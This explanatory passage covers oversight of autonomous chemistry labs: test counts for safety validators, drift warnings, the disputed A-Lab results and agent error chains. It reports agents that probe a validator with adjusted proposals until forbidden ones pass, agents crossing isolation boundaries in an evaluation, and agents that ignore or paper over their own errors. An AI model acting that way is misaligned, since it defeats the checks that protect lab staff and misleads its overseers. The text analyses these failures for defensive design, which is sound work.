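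At least one rehearsal should take place at night, without warning. If the person on call needs 20 minutes to wake up, log in and find the right button, a mixture that warms by 1.5 °C per minute will gain 30 °C in that time. Some processes are too fast for any person to stop. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of flash Joule heating, which uses electricity to take a material past 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds. For those processes, the equipment has to limit how much energy it can release.

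The chemist also needs to know whether the instruments did what the validator approved. She can compare the approved procedure, the limits in force when it ran, and the machines' own records. A physical measurement is a good extra check. If a bottle has lost 5.0 millilitres but the records account for only 4.4, the other 0.6 millilitres may have evaporated, or it may have been used in 20 unrecorded experiments of 30 microlitres each.

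Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose a record for such comparisons. It links each proposal to the safety check's decision, the command and the device's response, so a reader can tell a bad proposal from a blocked action or a broken machine. It also includes differences between the machines' clocks. If a heater's clock is three minutes slow, an ordinary log might show the heating starting before the chemist approved it. Zhang and colleagues have not yet finished testing the design's safety on real hardware.

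Somebody from outside the campaign should then try to work out who authorised each change, using only the records. They can list every difference between the first and latest versions of the limits and look for a name, date and reason for each. If they have to ask a colleague what happened, the record is incomplete. In Toronto, an outsider would have found a budget of 30 injections in the campaign record and an approval for only 20. At Ginkgo, they could not have learned from the published paper who chose the new reagents.

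### What 60 or 300 tests can show

Suppose a validator wrongly passes a fraction *p* of forbidden proposals. The chance that it refuses all of *n* independent test proposals is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 5% and the chemist submits 60 tests, this chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So if the validator does refuse all 60, its failure rate is probably below 5%. To find the 95% upper bound for any number of tests, she sets the chance equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*:

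*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The exact formula gives these bounds:

| Independent tests, all refused | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. A single failure raises the bound considerably. ChemTriage's one bad approval in 33 is a rate of 3%, but the 95% upper bound is about 14%. If the chemist fixes a failure, she has a different validator and should start counting again.

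The tests also have to be independent. Sending the same forbidden mixture 300 times to software with fixed rules amounts to one test. An AI reviewer's answers can vary, so repeats show how reliably it refuses that mixture, but not how it treats others. To get a useful bound on the failure rate, the tester needs to define a set of forbidden proposals and test a random sample from it.

The bound then applies only to that set. If all 300 tests contain forbidden pairs, she has learned nothing about the heater limit. If she divides 60 tests equally among six rules, each rule gets ten, and the bound for each is 26%. However many tests she runs, they won't cover violations she didn't think of, or reactions among three reagents that no chemist has recorded.

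Random tests can also understate the risk from a persistent agent. If 1% of forbidden proposals would pass and the agent submits 200 chosen at random, two will get through on average. But an agent that keeps adjusting a refused proposal until something works may quickly find the 1% that pass and then exploit them repeatedly.

A log of refusals can't show how often the software fails, because it leaves out the forbidden proposals that passed. Two laboratories could each log 12 refusals even if the agent in one made 12 forbidden proposals and the agent in the other made 120. The software in the first would have missed none, while the software in the second would have missed 108, or 90%. The 12 requests that the Toronto software refused or deferred therefore don't show how reliable it was.

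Checking completed experiments helps estimate how many broke the limits, but not how reliably the validator catches forbidden proposals. If the chemist examines a random 300 from a long campaign and finds none outside the limits, then probably less than 1% of the completed experiments broke them. But that may be because the agent rarely proposed anything forbidden, and the validator could still be missing half of the forbidden proposals it receives.

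### Signs of weakening control

Between tests, the chemist can watch for gradual changes, such as proposals starting to cluster at a boundary. To recognise this, she needs to know how many would be there by chance. Exactly half of her permitted mixtures contain the maximum 80 microlitres, because four reagents can make up a larger total in more ways than a smaller one. She should therefore expect about 31 mixtures at the maximum on a plate of 62, and 55 would be unusual.

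Experiments may crowd near a limit simply because the best results lie there. The crowding still matters, because more of the experiments now depend on the safety margin being right, and somebody will probably ask to raise the cap soon. It is better to review the hazards before anyone asks than when a promising result depends on the decision.

Frequent amendments are more worrying if they all widen the limits, if they often concern the same limit, or if nobody ever rejects a proposed one. The number of amendments matters less than what they permit. For example, raising the temperature limit for every mixture allows thousands of times as many new experiments as raising it for one named set of reagents.

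A reviewer who has never refused a plate may be working with an excellent agent or may have stopped reading. Planting flawed plates can help tell which, but it takes many of them. If the reviewer refuses all 20 planted plates, the upper bound on their miss rate is still 14%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 60, or one in every eight plates in a campaign of 480. A reviewer who saw that many flawed plates would probably read more carefully than usual, so the test would underestimate their usual miss rate.

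Refusals can also stop, as they did in Toronto after the first 52 minutes. The agent may have learned the rules, or a check may have crashed. Submitting one forbidden proposal each morning, with water as the test material so that it would be harmless if run, would show whether the checks still work.

### The A-Lab's permitted experiments and disputed conclusions

A laboratory can pass all these tests and still draw the wrong conclusions from permitted experiments. The best-documented example is the A-Lab's first major campaign, which ran for 17 days.

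People chose the targets before the laboratory began its work. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) took computer-predicted crystals from a database and excluded radioactive and very rare elements, along with mercury and arsenic because of their toxicity. They kept only certain types of compound, such as oxides and phosphates, and removed any they found in two large collections of published work. Calculations suggested that 146 of the 432 remaining candidates would be stable in air. From these, the team chose the ones whose starting materials it could easily get.

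The software then chose up to five recipes for each target, based on published syntheses of similar materials. Robots mixed and heated the powders. If the target made up no more than half of the product, another algorithm proposed new recipes. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in all.

The list fixed what the A-Lab tried to make, but not everything it made. In Szymanski and colleagues' account of the attempts at BaGdCrFeO₆, two of the first four recipes produced mostly barium chromate, which contains the carcinogenic form of chromium. Nothing suggests that anybody was exposed to it, but a reviewer who looked up only the hazards of the targets would have missed it. (Seven of the targets contain lead, which was not among the elements the team excluded as toxic.)

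The original abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets". Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, objected soon afterwards, then worked on a fuller critique with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University. According to Chemistry World (2024), they concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

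They criticised both the measurements and the claim of novelty. The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which a powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, somewhat like a fingerprint. Software then used Rietveld refinement, adjusting a model of the crystals until the calculated pattern matched the measured one. Palgrave called the work "very beginner" and said it had misidentified some compounds.

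Palgrave's objection about novelty was that two-thirds of the computed targets were just ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form. In an ordered crystal, as in all the computed targets, each kind of atom has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two kinds may share the same positions at random. For example, a 1995 paper had reported a material with the same composition as one target, Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, and suggested that the material's magnesium and nickel atoms were completely mixed.

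Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data that he argued confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, not what the best human could do outside it. That is a reasonable aim for a demonstration, but it doesn't settle whether the samples contained the compounds, which matters to anyone who wants to use them.

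In 2026 the journal published a correction. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, report that they re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and removed one compound that they had included by mistake in the software's training data. The totals changed as follows:

| | Original paper | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Reported as made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
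| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |

The re-analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 remaining successes. The other four may be real, but diffraction alone can't distinguish them from known compounds. The team did the re-analysis itself, although outside reviewers assessed it. It suggests that the software usually recognised the main product, which is better than the harshest critics implied.

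The team largely conceded the point about novelty. It said it had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", though few readers would have understood "novel compounds" that way. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", and the supplement lists earlier reports of the same or similar compositions for many of the targets.

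Every target was on the permitted list, and a validator that checked ingredients, quantities and temperatures would have passed every experiment.

### When a wrong answer guides the next experiment

The re-analysis came too late to affect what the A-Lab did. During the campaign, the software used its own reading of each pattern to decide whether to try another recipe. If it wrongly concluded that it had made a target, it would stop trying recipes for that target.

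A misreading could also affect other targets, because the A-Lab added each reaction it observed to a shared database and used it to skip recipes. One calcium compound had 72 possible experiments. The A-Lab had already observed that calcium hydroxide turns into calcium oxide when heated, so it skipped every recipe with calcium hydroxide, which left 48. The observation was correct, but if it had been wrong, the A-Lab would have dropped a third of its options over one misreading, and no limit on experiments would have revealed the mistake.

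Tests with known answers can catch some of these errors. The team trained its refinement software on eight patterns from a single compound and tried it on three mixtures of two other compounds, with reasonably accurate results. By the formula for forbidden proposals, three successes in three tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% even for mixtures of those two compounds, and the campaign's targets contained 33 elements. Separate neural networks, which the team trained for each target, identified the compounds before refinement. A laboratory could regularly slip in samples of known composition, including some that lack the target but look as if they might contain it.

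Drug research has the same problem. Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, reports on an AI chemistry agent that made a small error while checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver and bile system, and then carried on. Mukherjee is concerned about what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision.

This can happen when an agent uses the right tool on the wrong molecule. *DrugCoding* (2026) compared a specialised drug-discovery agent with three general ones. On one benchmark, wrong molecules affected 398 to 494 of each general agent's actions, while each had only about 60 failures in choosing a tool. The specialised agent had 111 actions affected by wrong molecules and 14 tool-choice failures. A format check would accept many of these requests, because a wrong molecule can still be a valid one.

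Agents may also ignore evidence of their own mistakes. *Crucible* (2026), which tests agents on computational chemistry, describes one that had to identify a compound. A tool showed that the agent's favoured candidate had the wrong molecular formula, but the agent still ranked it first and a candidate with the right formula second. Another agent lost half of its planned calculations and noted that the rest were not enough. It then estimated the missing value and submitted an answer twice the correct one.

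An early check may miss such errors. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) inserted disturbances into long scientific conversations and found that the effects could stay hidden for several turns, until the agent used the affected information again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 2,518 recorded runs, agents seldom noticed their own errors and often couldn't recover after the first one.

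That study uses a simple model to show why catching errors matters. In its example, an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of causing a failure at each step. If the agent or its supervisors have a 5% chance of correcting it at each step, half of all errors eventually cause a failure. If the chance of correction is 45%, a tenth do, since 5 / (5 + 45) = 10%.

The most useful time to check a result is therefore just before something depends on it. *Mozi* divides drug discovery into stages and requires each stage's output to pass a quality check before the next stage begins. It gives the example of an agent that picks a protein variant unrelated to the disease, which makes all later searches for a drug worthless. A similar check for the A-Lab could require a second kind of measurement before a reaction entered the shared database.

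### Equipment failures and thin incident reports

Failures that stop the machines are easier to find. The A-Lab processed 2,455 samples over a year and a half, and Szymanski and colleagues report an exception rate of about 3.9%. Mechanical problems, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, caused 89% of the exceptions. Broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of the samples, or roughly 12. The exception rate generally fell over time as staff learned what could go wrong and programmed responses to it.

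Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that jammed racks, spilled samples and missing ingredients still stop the A-Lab's work in 2026. These stoppages are visible, but *LabRobFail* (2026), a collection of robot failures in chemistry laboratories, also includes skipped steps and steps in the wrong order, which may leave a sample that looks normal. Its five categories (perception, grasping, motion, logic and safety) would make a good checklist for rehearsals in which staff cause a harmless fault and see whether it is detected.

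Much less public information is available about accidents. *Safe-SDL* lists four kinds of incident that autonomous laboratories have reported: reactions that overwhelmed the cooling, robot collisions, mistaken materials that led to incompatible mixtures, and departures from procedure that compromised biological containment. It gives no dates, places, injuries or counts. A reader can't tell whether reactions overwhelmed the cooling once or 50 times, or out of how many experiments, so the list is useful for designing tests but not for estimating risk.

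Published campaigns fill only part of this gap. Smith and colleagues disclosed two flawed plates and the number of plates they ran, which is more than many groups do. But teams choose which campaigns to publish, and a laboratory that had a fire may never write up the campaign.

The law does little to help find what the limits miss. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that agents in a 2026 software evaluation crossed boundaries meant to isolate them. It also says that new laws in California and New York require large AI companies to disclose an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property. A burst vial or an unapproved synthesis would fall far short of that threshold, even if such a company ran the laboratory.

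*Safe-SDL* recommends that laboratories record near misses and pool their data anonymously. Estimating risk from the pooled data would require the number of experiments as well as the number of incidents. Laboratories could also share how many forbidden proposals they submitted for each rule in their tests with water, and how many got through. This would reveal nothing about their unpublished chemistry, and they could do it without having had an accident first.
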